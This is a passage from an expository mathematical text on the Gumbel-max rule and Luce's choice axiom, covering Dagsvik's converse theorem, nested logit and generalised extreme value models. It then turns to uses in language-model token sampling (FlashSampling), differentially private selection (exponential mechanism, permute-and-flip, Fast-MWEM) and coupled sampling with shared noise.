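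Carson and colleagues report that mirrored noise fits better than Gumbel noise in all six datasets. However, they treat the plants as minimising cost and add the noise to that cost. Adding mirrored noise to cost is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to attractiveness, so their "mirrored" model for the plants is the ordinary Luce formula. In the table below, every row describes the noise as added to attractiveness.

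| Dataset | Choices | Options | Gumbel | Mirrored | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 1,182 | 4 | -1215.14 | -1213.21 | -1218.93 |
| Vehicles | 4,654 | 6 | -7394.62 | -7388.75 | -7389.50 |
| Crackers | 3,289 | 4 | -3347.61 | -3347.13 | -3344.51 |
| Deregulated plants | 227 | 15 | -339.07 | -345.35 | -343.21 |
| Public plants | 113 | 15 | -78.46 | -86.30 | -82.38 |
| Regulated plants | 292 | 15 | -359.74 | -364.99 | -365.96 |

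On this reading, mirrored noise fits the consumers better than Gumbel noise does, but fits the plants worse. The clearest consumer result is for vehicles, where the observed choices are about 350 times as probable under the mirrored model as under the Gumbel model. For crackers the factor is only 1.6, and normal noise fits better than both. For fishing the factor is about 7, but the two models' predicted probabilities are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.998.

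## What happens when the noise is dependent, unequal or not simply added?

The theorem that singles out Gumbel noise assumes that the noise terms are independent, share one distribution and are added to fixed scores. If we drop only the assumption that the noise is added, Luce's formula can hold for noisy scores with almost any shape of distribution, but all of these models are the Gumbel-max rule with the noisy scores on a different scale. Giving the options noise of different spreads breaks the formula. The formula still holds if the noise terms are dependent because every option shares the same random shock, but not if only some options share it.

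### Powers instead of sums

Suppose option $i$'s total $X_i$ has the distribution function $F(x)^{w_i}$, where $F$ is any continuous distribution function. The totals are independent, but they are no longer sums of a score and a noise term. If $w_i$ is a whole number, $X_i$ is the largest of $w_i$ independent draws from $F$, like the best idea of a firm with $w_i$ scientists. A fractional power also works, because $F(x)^{w_i}$ still rises from 0 to 1.

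Option $i$ wins with a total of at most $x$ if its total is some $y \le x$ and all its rivals are below $y$. The rivals' combined distribution function is $F^{W-w_i}$, where $W$ is the sum of all the weights, so

$$P(i \text{ wins and } \max \le x) = \int_{-\infty}^{x} F(y)^{W-w_i}\,d\left(F(y)^{w_i}\right) = w_i\int_0^{F(x)} t^{W-1}\,dt = \frac{w_i}{W}\,F(x)^W.$$

The middle step uses the earlier change of variable $t = F(y)$. Letting $x$ go to infinity leaves $w_i/W$, which is Luce's formula. The other factor, $F(x)^W$, is the distribution function of the maximum, so the winner and the maximum are independent, as they are with Gumbel noise. Liu calls the distributions $F^w$ the Lehmann family of $F$ and proves both properties this way.

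We can draw a total from $F^w$ by raising a uniform number $U$ to the power $1/w$ and applying the inverse of $F$ to the result. The table shows the results for the hand-worked draw, with uniform numbers 0.20, 0.90 and 0.50 and four choices of $F$.

| Choice of $F$ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.704 | 0.031 |
| Standard normal | -1.75 | 0.54 | -1.86 |
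| Standard Gumbel | -1.169 | 1.046 | -1.243 |
| Fréchet with $\alpha = 1$ | 0.311 | 2.847 | 0.289 |

The first row contains the keys of the reservoir method, and the third the totals of the Gumbel-max rule. Each other row is the first with an increasing function applied to every entry, so option 2 wins in every row. Liu proves this in general. If totals have the distribution functions $F^{w_i}$, then applying $G^{-1}(F(x))$ to each gives totals with the distribution functions $G^{w_i}$, and the winner stays the same when $F$ and $G$ are continuous.

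The normal row is consistent with our earlier result that normal noise violates Luce's axiom, because that result applies to noise added to scores. A total with distribution function $\Phi^{0.5}$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, is not a normal variable plus a constant, since changing the weight changes the shape of the distribution as well as its position.

With the Gumbel distribution, the power $w$ only shifts the noise by $\log w$, so we can draw all the noise from one distribution and add the scores afterwards. No other distribution does this for every $w$, because only the Gumbel is stable under shifts alone. With the Fréchet distribution in the last row, the power multiplies the noise by $w$ instead.

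### Dagsvik's converse

Dagsvik (2014), in *What independent random utility representations are equivalent to the IIA assumption?*, proves that no independent totals outside the power family satisfy Luce's formula, provided that menus may contain any number of options with the same weight. ("IIA" stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives.) He assumes that an option's weight determines the distribution function of its total, and that this function is strictly increasing and has a continuous derivative.

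The proof sets one option of weight $w$ against $m$ rivals of weight 1. Let $F_w$ and $F_1$ be the two distribution functions. If the option's total is $x$, each rival falls below it with probability $F_1(x)$. Write $Y$ for this probability, which is random because the option's total is. The rivals are independent, so the option beats all of them with probability $Y^m$, and its overall chance of winning is the average of $Y^m$. Luce's formula requires

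$$E\left[Y^m\right] = \frac{w}{w+m} \quad \text{for } m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

These averages are the moments of $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1. Felix Hausdorff proved in 1921 that the moments of a variable on a bounded interval determine its distribution completely, a theorem we have already used for menus with equally many copies of two options. The distribution function $y^w$ has the required moments, because

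$$\int_0^1 y^m\,w y^{w-1}\,dy = \frac{w}{w+m}.$$

It is therefore the distribution function of $Y$, which means that $F_w(x) = F_1(x)^w$.

In the running example, option 1 has 2.5 times the weight of option 3. It must beat one copy of option 3 with probability 0.714, two copies at once with probability 0.556, and three with probability 0.455. Only the distribution function $y^{2.5}$ gives the required probability for every number of copies.

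Dagsvik concludes that each total has the same distribution as $H(w\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a Fréchet variable with $\alpha = 1$ and $H$ is any strictly increasing function. The logarithm of $w\varepsilon$ is $\log w$ plus standard Gumbel noise, so every such model is the Gumbel-max rule after an increasing change of scale. Choices depend only on the order of the totals, so we cannot infer the right scale from them.

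The theorem does not hold without the unlimited copies. Suppose four options have equal weights. Three have totals drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the fourth has a total of 0.211 or 0.789 ($1/2 \pm 1/\sqrt{12}$) with equal probability. The fourth option's total has mean 1/2, mean square 1/3 and mean cube 1/4, the same as a uniform variable. It therefore beats one, two or three uniform rivals with the right probabilities, and Luce's formula holds on every menu of these four options. But if we add a fourth uniform rival, the non-uniform option wins with probability 0.194 instead of 0.2. A smooth distribution with the same first three moments would also work.

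Lindberg and Smith (2016), in *A note on a recent paper by Dagsvik on IIA*, point out that Lindberg's 2012 thesis already contained a counterexample without expandable menus, so they call the word "equivalent" in Dagsvik's title somewhat misleading. The thesis also contained the main result. Yellott had copied all the options equally, and Lindberg extended this idea by allowing different numbers of copies for different options. He let the number of rivals tend to infinity, which required a complicated condition on how the densities behave near the top of their range. Dagsvik instead uses every value of $m$ and applies Hausdorff's theorem.

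Lindberg and Smith say that Dagsvik was a specially invited reviewer of the thesis. Smith was its official opponent, so neither side is disinterested. They credit Dagsvik with a simpler proof under stronger assumptions, which seems fair. For example, Lindberg proves that all the totals range over the same interval, which Dagsvik assumes.

### Gumbel noise with unequal scales

Suppose the noise is again added, but option 1 has standard Gumbel noise $G_1$ and option 2 has noise $2G_2$, which is twice as spread out. Let $r$ be the ratio of option 1's weight to option 2's, so option 1's score exceeds option 2's by $\log r$.

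Each Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable, so we can write $G_1 = -\log E_1$ and $G_2 = -\log E_2$. Option 1 wins when $\log r - \log E_1$ exceeds $-2\log E_2$, or equivalently when $E_1 < rE_2^2$. Averaging over $E_2$ gives

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = 1 - \int_0^\infty e^{-v - rv^2}\,dv.$$

| Weight ratio $r$ | Luce's formula | Unequal scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
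| 1 | 0.500 | 0.454 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.659 |

Under Luce's formula, doubling option 1's weight doubles its odds. Here the three doublings multiply the odds by 1.59, 1.54 and 1.50.

Choosing new weights does not restore Luce's formula when one option's noise is more variable. Testing this takes more than two options, because with only two, some pair of weights fits any probability. At equal scores, option 1's odds against the more variable option 2 are 0.833. If these odds were a ratio of weights, option 1 would beat two independent copies of option 2 with probability 0.833/2.833, or 0.294. The actual probability is 0.242. A second copy helps option 2 more than Luce's formula allows, because the largest of several totals rises faster as copies are added when the totals are widely spread.

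Dagsvik's theorem gives the same result, since $\exp(-e^{-x/2})$ is not a power of $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The winner and the maximum are also no longer independent. At equal scores, option 2 wins only slightly more often than option 1 overall, but when the winning total is above 5, option 2 wins about twelve times as often as option 1.

### A shock common to all options

Adding the same random amount $Z$ to every total, so that option $i$ has $a_i + Z + G_i$, doesn't change the winner, as with the equally correlated noise in Thurstone's Case V. Luce's formula therefore still holds, although $Z$ can have any distribution and the combined noise $Z + G_i$ is generally not Gumbel. This shows that Yellott's theorem fails without independence. If $Z$ is independent of the Gumbel terms, the winning total also remains independent of which option wins.

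A common shock can be hard to recognise. Let $N$ be a standard normal variable and let

$$Z = -\log\left(\sqrt{2}\,|N|\right).$$

If $G$ is standard Gumbel noise independent of $Z$, then $Z + \tfrac12 G$ is also standard Gumbel. Suppose each option in the running example receives the noise $Z + \tfrac12 G_i$, with the same $Z$ for all three. Each noise term on its own has the distribution that the Gumbel-max rule requires. But the shared $Z$ doesn't affect which option wins, so only the half-sized noise matters, and the options win with probabilities 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, as we found earlier for a noise scale of 0.5.

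The same construction works for any $\tau$ between 0 and 1, with noise $Z + \tau G_i$ and a suitable distribution for $Z$. The joint distribution function of the noise terms is then

$$\exp\left(-\left[e^{-x_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{-x_n/\tau}\right]^{\tau}\right).$$

Any two noise terms have correlation $1 - \tau^2$, the fraction of their variance that they share. The econometrics textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* shows that the choice probabilities for this distribution are the softmax of the scores $a_i/\tau$. Since $\tau$ only rescales the scores, we can't estimate it from choices when the scale of the scores is unknown.

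### The red bus and the blue bus

Correlation matters when some options share more of their noise than others do. In the standard example, travellers choose a car or a bus equally often. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except that one is red and the other blue. This gives nobody a new reason to leave their car at home, so we would expect shares close to 50, 25 and 25 percent. Luce's formula instead gives all three options equal weight, so the car's share falls from a half to a third.

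Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using recordings of a symphony as his example. Faro (2023), in *The Luce model with replicas*, credits McFadden with making the bus version famous, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call the problem the main shortcoming of Luce's model.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. If three options split evenly in every pairwise choice, any Thurstone model must give them equal scores, so each wins a third of the time when all three are offered.

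McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) extends this argument to every model in which the choice probabilities depend only on the options' average scores. The psychologist Amos Tversky had shown in 1972 that such models must rank options in the same order on every menu. If a pony is chosen more often than a bicycle from a menu of three, it must also be chosen more often when only those two are offered. McFadden's example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim violates this condition. The pony is chosen half the time from the menu of three and each bicycle a quarter of the time, but when the pony is paired with either bicycle, each is chosen half the time. McFadden concludes that a useful model has to take account of how similar the options are.

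He suggests letting tastes vary between people. Someone who prefers animals to machines will probably prefer the pony to both bicycles, so a strong taste like this acts as a shock that the bicycles share. A second bicycle then takes customers mainly from the first.

### Nested logit

The shared shock $Z$ lets us write an exact formula for this idea. We give the car its own standard Gumbel noise and give the two buses $Z + \tau G_2$ and $Z + \tau G_3$. Each of the three noise terms is still standard Gumbel. The two buses' noise terms have correlation $1 - \tau^2$, and the car's is independent of both.

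To find the car's share, we merge the buses. With all the scores at zero, the larger of the two bus totals is at most $x$ with probability

$$\exp\left(-\left[2e^{-x/\tau}\right]^{\tau}\right) = \exp\left(-2^{\tau}e^{-x}\right).$$

This is a Gumbel variable with location $\log 2^\tau$, so the pair of buses is equivalent to a single option of weight $2^\tau$. The car has weight 1, so it is chosen with probability $1/(1 + 2^\tau)$.

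| $\tau$ | Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.373 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.25 | 0.938 | 0.457 | 0.272 |
| Limit as $\tau$ approaches 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Even a correlation of 0.75 between the buses raises the car's share only about halfway from Luce's one third to the expected half. The buses have to be almost perfect substitutes for the car's share to stay nearly unchanged when the second bus is added.

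In general, a group of options with weights $w_k$ has the combined weight $\left(\sum_k w_k^{1/\tau}\right)^\tau$. Luce's formula, applied to these combined weights, gives the probability that each group contains the winner. Within the winning group, the shared shock cancels, and each option's probability of winning is proportional to $w_k^{1/\tau}$. Economists call this model nested logit. If options 2 and 3 of the running example form a group with $\tau$ = 0.5, their combined weight is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.361, compared with 0.5 for independent noise.

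| Menu | Option | Independent noise | Options 2 and 3 grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.692 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.581 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.129 |

The odds of option 1 against option 2 are 1.67 when they are the only options and 2.00 when option 3 is present, so Luce's axiom fails. The product rule for pairs fails too, because option 2 beats option 3 more often than their results against option 1 imply.

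*Multiple Choice* warns against reading the formulas as a choice in two steps, first between car and bus and then between colours, although they look like one. The model describes how readily one option replaces another, not the order in which people decide.

The chapter also fits the model to survey data on 2,779 business trips between Toronto and Montreal, with car and air in one group and train and bus in the other. The estimate of $\tau$ is 0.24 for car and air, which means a correlation of 0.94. For train and bus it is 1, the largest value the model allows, so the fit shows no sign of the similarity that the story of the buses might suggest. A model with normal noise and unrestricted correlations gives a similar result, with a correlation of 0.99 between car and air.

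Assuming independence can change a forecast considerably. The standard model, with independent Gumbel noise, predicts that cutting the railway's travel time by a third would raise the train's share from 17 to 31 percent, while the unrestricted normal model predicts a rise to 24 percent. Nested logit is much easier to compute than the normal model, but the analyst must choose the groups in advance, and a poor choice leaves out any correlation between them.

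### A general formula, and max-stability without Luce's axiom

Nested logit belongs to a larger class, called generalised extreme value models, which McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, developed for people choosing among many dwellings in several communities. Each model comes from a function $G(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ of positive numbers. The main condition is that multiplying every $y_i$ by the same factor multiplies $G$ by that factor. (Further conditions on the signs of its derivatives and on its growth ensure that the formula below is a genuine distribution function.) The joint distribution function of the totals is

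$$P(X_1 \le x_1, \dots, X_n \le x_n) = \exp\left(-G(w_1e^{-x_1}, \dots, w_ne^{-x_n})\right).$$

If we set every $x_i$ to the same value $x$, the common factor $e^{-x}$ comes out of $G$. The largest total is therefore a Gumbel variable with location $\log G(w_1, \dots, w_n)$. To find the chance that option $i$ wins, we differentiate with respect to $x_i$, set all the arguments equal to $x$, and integrate over $x$. Writing $G_i$ for the derivative of $G$ in its $i$th argument, we get

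$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_iG_i(w)\,e^{-x}\exp\left(-G(w)e^{-x}\right)dx = \frac{w_i\,G_i(w)}{G(w)}.$$

If $G$ is the plain sum $y_1 + \dots + y_n$, every $G_i$ is 1 and this is Luce's formula. For the car and the two buses, $G$ is $y_1 + (y_2^{1/\tau} + y_3^{1/\tau})^\tau$.

All of these models are max-stable. Suppose we draw the whole list of noise terms $n$ times independently and keep the largest value for each option. This raises the joint distribution function to the power $n$, which multiplies $G$ by $n$ and so only shifts every option's noise up by $\log n$. The traveller's choice probabilities therefore stay the same. For example, if $n$ independent fleets each contain a car, a red bus and a blue bus, with correlation only inside a fleet, the traveller still picks some car with probability 0.414 when $\tau$ is 0.5. So max-stable noise can satisfy the invariance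 under copying and still violate Luce's axiom, unless the noise terms are also independent.

Without independence, max-stability hardly restricts choices. Dagsvik reports his own mid-1990s findings that generalised extreme value models can approximate any random utility model, meaning any joint distribution of totals, as closely as we like.

Max-stability with partial dependence can also follow from a weaker form of the axiom. Dagsvik (1993), in *Discrete and continuous choice, max-stable processes and independence from irrelevant attributes*, studies people who choose a place to live and a quantity of goods at the same time. He applies Luce's condition only to the choice of place, with the quantity held fixed. Under his other assumptions, the best attainable totals for different quantities then have a max-stable joint distribution, but they need not be independent, because the same place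 can be best for several quantities.

### When every winner has the same distribution of winning totals

With independent Gumbel noise, the winning total has the same distribution whichever option wins. This is also true in the bus example. If we integrate only up to $x$, the integral above equals the probability of winning times $\exp(-G(w)e^{-x})$, so the winner and the maximum are still independent.

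We earlier used this independence to derive Luce's axiom, but that argument also required the withdrawn option's noise to be independent of the others'. When the blue bus wins, the shock it shares with the red bus was probably high, so the red bus probably did well too. With $\tau$ = 0.5, the red bus is the runner-up in 71 percent of the blue bus's wins, compared with 50 percent under Luce's axiom.

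Fosgerau and colleagues ask which joint distributions have the invariance property that we met with the lunch restaurants. They separate each option's own distribution from the way the options depend on one another. A copula $C$ describes the dependence, by giving the joint distribution function in terms of the separate ones:

$$P(X_1 \le x_1, \dots, X_n \le x_n) = C\left(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\right).$$

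For independent totals, $C$ is the product of its arguments. Their theorem covers smooth extreme-value copulas. Extreme-value copulas satisfy $C(u_1^t, \dots, u_n^t) = C(u_1, \dots, u_n)^t$ for every positive $t$. Independence and the dependence between the buses both satisfy this equation. For the copulas covered by the theorem, the invariance property holds on the full menu and every smaller one exactly when the options' distribution functions again belong to the power family, meaning that they are positive powers of one another.

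Suppose bidders in an auction receive unequal and correlated signals about an item's value, with distributions of this kind, and all use the same increasing rule to turn a signal into a bid. The winning bid then has the same distribution whoever wins, so its size doesn't help identify the winner.

The condition on the copula excludes some cases in which the winner and the maximum are independent. Let option 1 win with probability 0.6 and option 2 with probability 0.4, draw the winning total $M$ separately from a standard Gumbel distribution, and give the loser the total $M - 1$. The winner and the maximum are independent by construction, but the two options' distribution functions are not powers of each other. Fosgerau and colleagues say such exceptions arise because invariance depends only on how the joint distribution behaves where all the totals are nearly equal. We can change the rest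 of the distribution without affecting invariance.

For noise added to scores, Strauss had proposed a complete answer in 1979. It says that the winning total has the same distribution for every winner, at all possible scores, exactly when the noise has a joint distribution function of the form

$$\varphi\left(G(e^{-x_1}, \dots, e^{-x_n})\right).$$

Here, multiplying all the arguments of $G$ by a factor $c$ multiplies $G$ by some fixed positive power of $c$, and $\varphi$ can be any function that makes the expression a distribution function. Robertson and Strauss published a proof in *A characterization theorem for random utility variables* (1981), but according to Fosgerau and colleagues, it was incomplete, and Lindberg, Eriksson and Mattsson finished it in 1995.

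For independent Gumbel noise, $\varphi(t) = e^{-t}$ and $G$ is the plain sum. Adding an independent common shock changes $\varphi$ but not $G$, while grouping the buses changes $G$. The same integration as before shows that option $i$ wins with probability proportional to $w_iG_i(w)$, whatever $\varphi$ is, so only changes to $G$ affect the choice probabilities.

If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed with a finite mean, a much weaker condition is enough to identify the Gumbel distribution. The winning total need only have the same average whichever option wins, according to a 2007 proof by de Palma and Kilani that Fosgerau and colleagues cite. In the restaurant example, if diners were equally satisfied on average at every restaurant, however good or bad each one is, the noise would have to be Gumbel.

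## How is the rule used to select at random, and where does a computer depart from it?

Programs use the Gumbel-max rule to split the work of one random choice among several processors, to choose an option without revealing much about confidential data, and to compare the outputs two models would have produced with the same noise. These programs all use rounded numbers, and rounding cuts off the largest noise values, so very unlikely options are selected less often than they should be.

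### Splitting a choice between machines

If a list is split into parts, its largest number is the largest of the parts' maxima. Suppose one machine holds option 1 of the running example and another holds options 2 and 3. Each adds noise to its own scores and returns its largest total and the corresponding option. In the hand-worked draw, the first machine returns -1.169 for option 1 and the second returns 1.046 for option 2, so option 2 is selected, just as it would be on a single machine.

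This works for any kind of noise, because it only rearranges a search for a maximum. Interval-cutting can also be split, but in two stages. Each machine reports the sum of its weights, and a random number is used to choose a machine in proportion to those sums. That machine then picks an option. With Gumbel noise, comparing the reported maxima replaces the first stage, so neither machine has to add up its weights. As we saw, the larger of the totals for options 2 and 3 beats option 1's half the time, which is how often each machine should win.

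Ruiz and colleagues use this to speed up the last step of a language model, which scores every token in the vocabulary and picks one. An ordinary program writes all the scores to the main memory of the graphics processor (GPU), then runs separate routines to read them back and sample. If several GPUs share the vocabulary, they must also exchange all their scores. Their method, FlashSampling, computes the scores in small blocks, adds the noise while each block is still in fast memory on the chip, and keeps only the block's largest total and the token that produced it.

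The table gives the time in microseconds to compute the scores and pick a token for each text, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

| Texts at once | GPUs | FlashSampling | Gumbel-max on stored scores | Softmax, then sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 334 | 385 | 462 |
| 16 | 8 | 87 | 164 | 242 |
| 64 | 1 | 344 | 439 | 537 |
| 64 | 8 | 96 | 204 | 313 |
| 256 | 1 | 677 | 670 | 853 |
| 256 | 8 | 150 | 451 | 689 |

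The gain is largest with eight GPUs, because FlashSampling sends its few numbers while the GPUs are still computing. The gain disappears on a single GPU with 256 texts, because FlashSampling's matrix multiplication is slower than the chip maker's. On the H200, one of the four GPU models tested, FlashSampling took about one and a half times as long in this case as Gumbel-max on stored scores.

These times cover only the last step. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, FlashSampling cut the total time per token by up to 10.2 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The cut was at most 2.7 percent for a model with 70 billion parameters, where the rest of the model takes most of the time.

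### The cost of one noise draw per option

Interval-cutting needs only one random number, but it goes through the scores several times: to find the largest (so that the exponentials do not overflow), to add up the exponentials, and to form running sums and search them. The Gumbel-max rule goes through the scores once. It needs a random number and two logarithms for every option, but a GPU can handle thousands of options at once, and moving data in and out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

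Ruiz and colleagues measured what share of the last step's time sampling took. With 64 texts at once, it was 28.7 percent for softmax followed by sampling, 11.4 percent for Gumbel-max on stored scores, and 6.0 percent for FlashSampling.

The first of these figures comes from PyTorch's multinomial function, which itself uses the Gumbel-max rule internally, as Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, so it doesn't really measure interval-cutting. The gap between 28.7 and 11.4 percent therefore mostly reflects a softmax that the rule doesn't need, plus the extra routines around it. *DiFR* (2025) compares the two methods directly but gives no timings. It reports that most modern programs for running language models, including vLLM, use the Gumbel-max rule because it is more efficient on GPUs than interval-cutting. Interval-cutting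 should still take less computation on a processor that handles options one at a time, when normalised probabilities are already available.

Many services exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Setting those tokens' scores to minus infinity makes the rule sample exactly from the rest. One way to choose the tokens is to keep the $k$ highest scores, which requires only comparisons. Another common method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to some level such as 0.95, so it needs the normalising sum that the rule otherwise avoids. Ruiz and colleagues skip most of that computation by keeping the top $k$ first and applying top-p only to those.

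### Choosing without revealing the data

Suppose an organisation wants to announce which of three proposals its members prefer without revealing how any one member voted. A random procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

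The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, achieves this for choices from a list. Let $r_i$ be a rating of option $i$ computed from the data, such as its number of votes, and let $\Delta$ be the most that one person's record can change any rating. The mechanism chooses option $i$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon r_i}{2\Delta}\right).$$

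This is a softmax, so we can sample from it using the Gumbel-max rule with scores $a_i = \varepsilon r_i/2\Delta$. Adding Gumbel noise of scale $2\Delta/\varepsilon$ directly to the ratings gives the same choice.

The mechanism is private because one person's record changes each score by at most $\varepsilon/2$. It therefore changes each weight, and also the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. An option's probability is its weight divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

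Suppose the proposals receive 100, 90 and 82 votes, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. One person can change a count by 1, so the scores are 5, 4.5 and 4.1. The probabilities are then 0.497, 0.301 and 0.202, almost the same as in the running example. If one supporter of the first proposal withdraws, its probability falls to 0.484. An observer who sees only the announced winner therefore learns very little about that person, but the organisation announces the wrong winner about half the time. With ten times as many votes for each proposal and the same $\varepsilon$, the first would win more than 99 percent of the time.

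### Fast-MWEM draws only the noise it needs

Some private algorithms make such choices thousands of times, from very long lists. One is MWEM (multiplicative weights exponential mechanism), which builds an artificial dataset that gives answers close to the real dataset's on a list of $m$ statistical queries. In each round, it uses the exponential mechanism to find a query for which the artificial data gives a poor answer, then adjusts the data to reduce the error. Each round must therefore rate all $m$ queries.

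Haris and colleagues reduce this to roughly $\sqrt m$ queries per round. The error on a query is the inner product (the sum of products of matching entries) of a fixed list of numbers describing the query and the current difference between the real and artificial data. Existing search indexes can find the largest inner products without computing them all. Their algorithm, Fast-MWEM, uses such an index to retrieve the $k = \sqrt m$ queries with the highest scores, then adds noise to those scores.

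Let $M$ be the largest total so far and $L$ the lowest score retrieved. Every query not retrieved has a score of at most $L$, so its total can exceed $M$ only if its noise exceeds $B = M - L$. Gumbel noise exceeds $B$ with probability $1 - \exp(-e^{-B})$. The program draws from a binomial distribution how many of these queries have noise above $B$, chooses that many at random, and generates noise above $B$ only for them.

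$M$ is at least $L$ plus the largest of the first $k$ noise terms, so $B$ is at least as large as that noise term. By symmetry, one more Gumbel number has probability $1/(k+1)$ of exceeding the largest of $k$ others, so on average at most $(m-k)/(k+1)$ of the remaining queries need noise. With 10,000 queries, the program draws noise for 100 and then for at most about 98 more on average, and the winner still has exactly the softmax distribution.

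However, fast indexes sometimes miss a high-scoring query. Suppose a missed query can have a score up to $c$ above $L$. Haris and colleagues prove that if the program ignores such misses, each choice is still private, but with $\varepsilon + 2c$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Lowering $B$ by $c$ restores the original guarantee but requires about $e^c$ times as many noise draws.

On artificial data with 10,000 to 100,000 queries, Fast-MWEM's running time with the best index grew roughly as $\sqrt m$, and its errors were about the same as for a full search. In a second test, on linear programs with 300,000 to 1.5 million constraints, that index again saved time, but another popular type of index gave no speed-up.

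A 2017 paper by Mussmann, Levy and Ermon introduced the idea of generating noise only where it could affect the result. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models whose token scores depend on a computationally intensive look-ahead at the text that would follow. Bounds on the scores let the program skip the look-ahead for most of the vocabulary.

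### Exponential noise gives permute-and-flip

Privacy does not require Gumbel noise. If we fix the noise of every option except $i$, then $i$ wins when its own noise exceeds some threshold. One person's record can lower $i$'s score by up to $\varepsilon/2$ and raise its best rival's by up to $\varepsilon/2$, so the threshold rises by at most $\varepsilon$. The choice is private if raising the threshold by $\varepsilon$ never reduces the chance of exceeding it by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$.

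Gumbel noise meets this condition by a clear margin except at very high thresholds. Exponential noise with mean 1 exceeds a positive threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, so it meets the condition exactly. Normal noise with any fixed standard deviation fails it, because its tail falls off ever faster as the threshold rises.

With exponential noise, the rule chooses each option with the same probability as permute-and-flip, which Ryan McKenna and Daniel Sheldon introduced in 2020. Permute-and-flip goes through the options in random order, flips a biased coin for each, and selects the first option whose coin comes up heads. The coin for option $i$ comes up heads with probability $e^{a_i - a_{\max}}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the highest score. This probability is 1 for the option with the highest score, so the procedure always ends.

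Comparing each noisy total with $a_{\max}$ shows that the two agree. Option $i$'s total exceeds $a_{\max}$ with probability $e^{-(a_{\max} - a_i)}$, the same as its chance of heads. Exponential variables are memoryless, so when a total exceeds $a_{\max}$, the excess has the same distribution for every option. The options whose totals exceed $a_{\max}$ are therefore equally likely to have the largest total, just as the options with heads are equally likely to come first in a random order.

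The exponential mechanism works like permute-and-flip, except that an option that gets tails goes back into the pool before the next draw. The winner then has the softmax distribution. Permute-and-flip removes failed options, which makes the best one more likely to win.

| Option | Votes | Exponential mechanism | Permute-and-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.497 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.301 | 0.262 |
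| 3 | 82 | 0.202 | 0.162 |

At the same $\varepsilon$, the winner falls short of the best option by an average of 6.6 votes with the exponential mechanism and 5.5 with permute-and-flip. McKenna and Sheldon proved that the average shortfall is never larger with permute-and-flip. Permute-and-flip violates Luce's axiom, as we saw for exponential noise, but someone who wants a private choice of a good option has no particular reason to care about constant odds.

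### Two distributions, one set of noise

If we use the same Gumbel numbers to sample from two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same options, each sample has the right distribution on its own, but the two samples are not independent.

Both samples are option $i$ if, for every rival $j$,

$$G_i > G_j + \log\frac{p_j}{p_i} \quad\text{and}\quad G_i > G_j + \log\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

Only the larger of the two logarithms matters. The condition is therefore that option $i$ wins a single Gumbel-max draw in which its own weight is 1 and each rival's weight is the larger of $p_j/p_i$ and $q_j/q_i$. Adding up over $i$ gives

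$$P(\text{same option}) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(p_j/p_i,\; q_j/q_i)}.$$

Let $p$ be the running example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and let $q$ be the reverse, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). For option 1, the inner sum is 1 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 5, which contributes 1/5, or 0.2. Option 3 also contributes 0.2 by symmetry, and option 2 contributes 1/4.333, or 0.231. The samples therefore agree with probability 0.631, compared with 0.29 if each used separate noise.

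No method can make the two samples agree with probability above 0.7 here, because both can be option $i$ with probability at most $\min(p_i, q_i)$, and these minima add up to 0.7. The Gumbel-max rule always reaches this limit when there are only two options, but it can fall slightly short when there are more. If the minima add up to $1-d$, the maxima add up to $1+d$. Every ratio in the inner sum for option $i$ is at most $\max(p_j,q_j)/\min(p_i,q_i)$, so the chance of agreement is at least $(1-d)/(1+d)$. In the example, this lower bound is 0.538.

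In return, neither sampler needs to know the other's distribution, so two computers that share only a random seed can draw their samples separately. *DiFR*, a paper on checking whether a provider ran the language model it claims to have run, notes that small numerical differences between machines can lead to different tokens even with the same seed. The bound suggests such disagreements should be rare. If the differences amount to $d$ = 0.001, the two machines pick the same token at least 99.8 percent of the time.

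### What would have happened otherwise?

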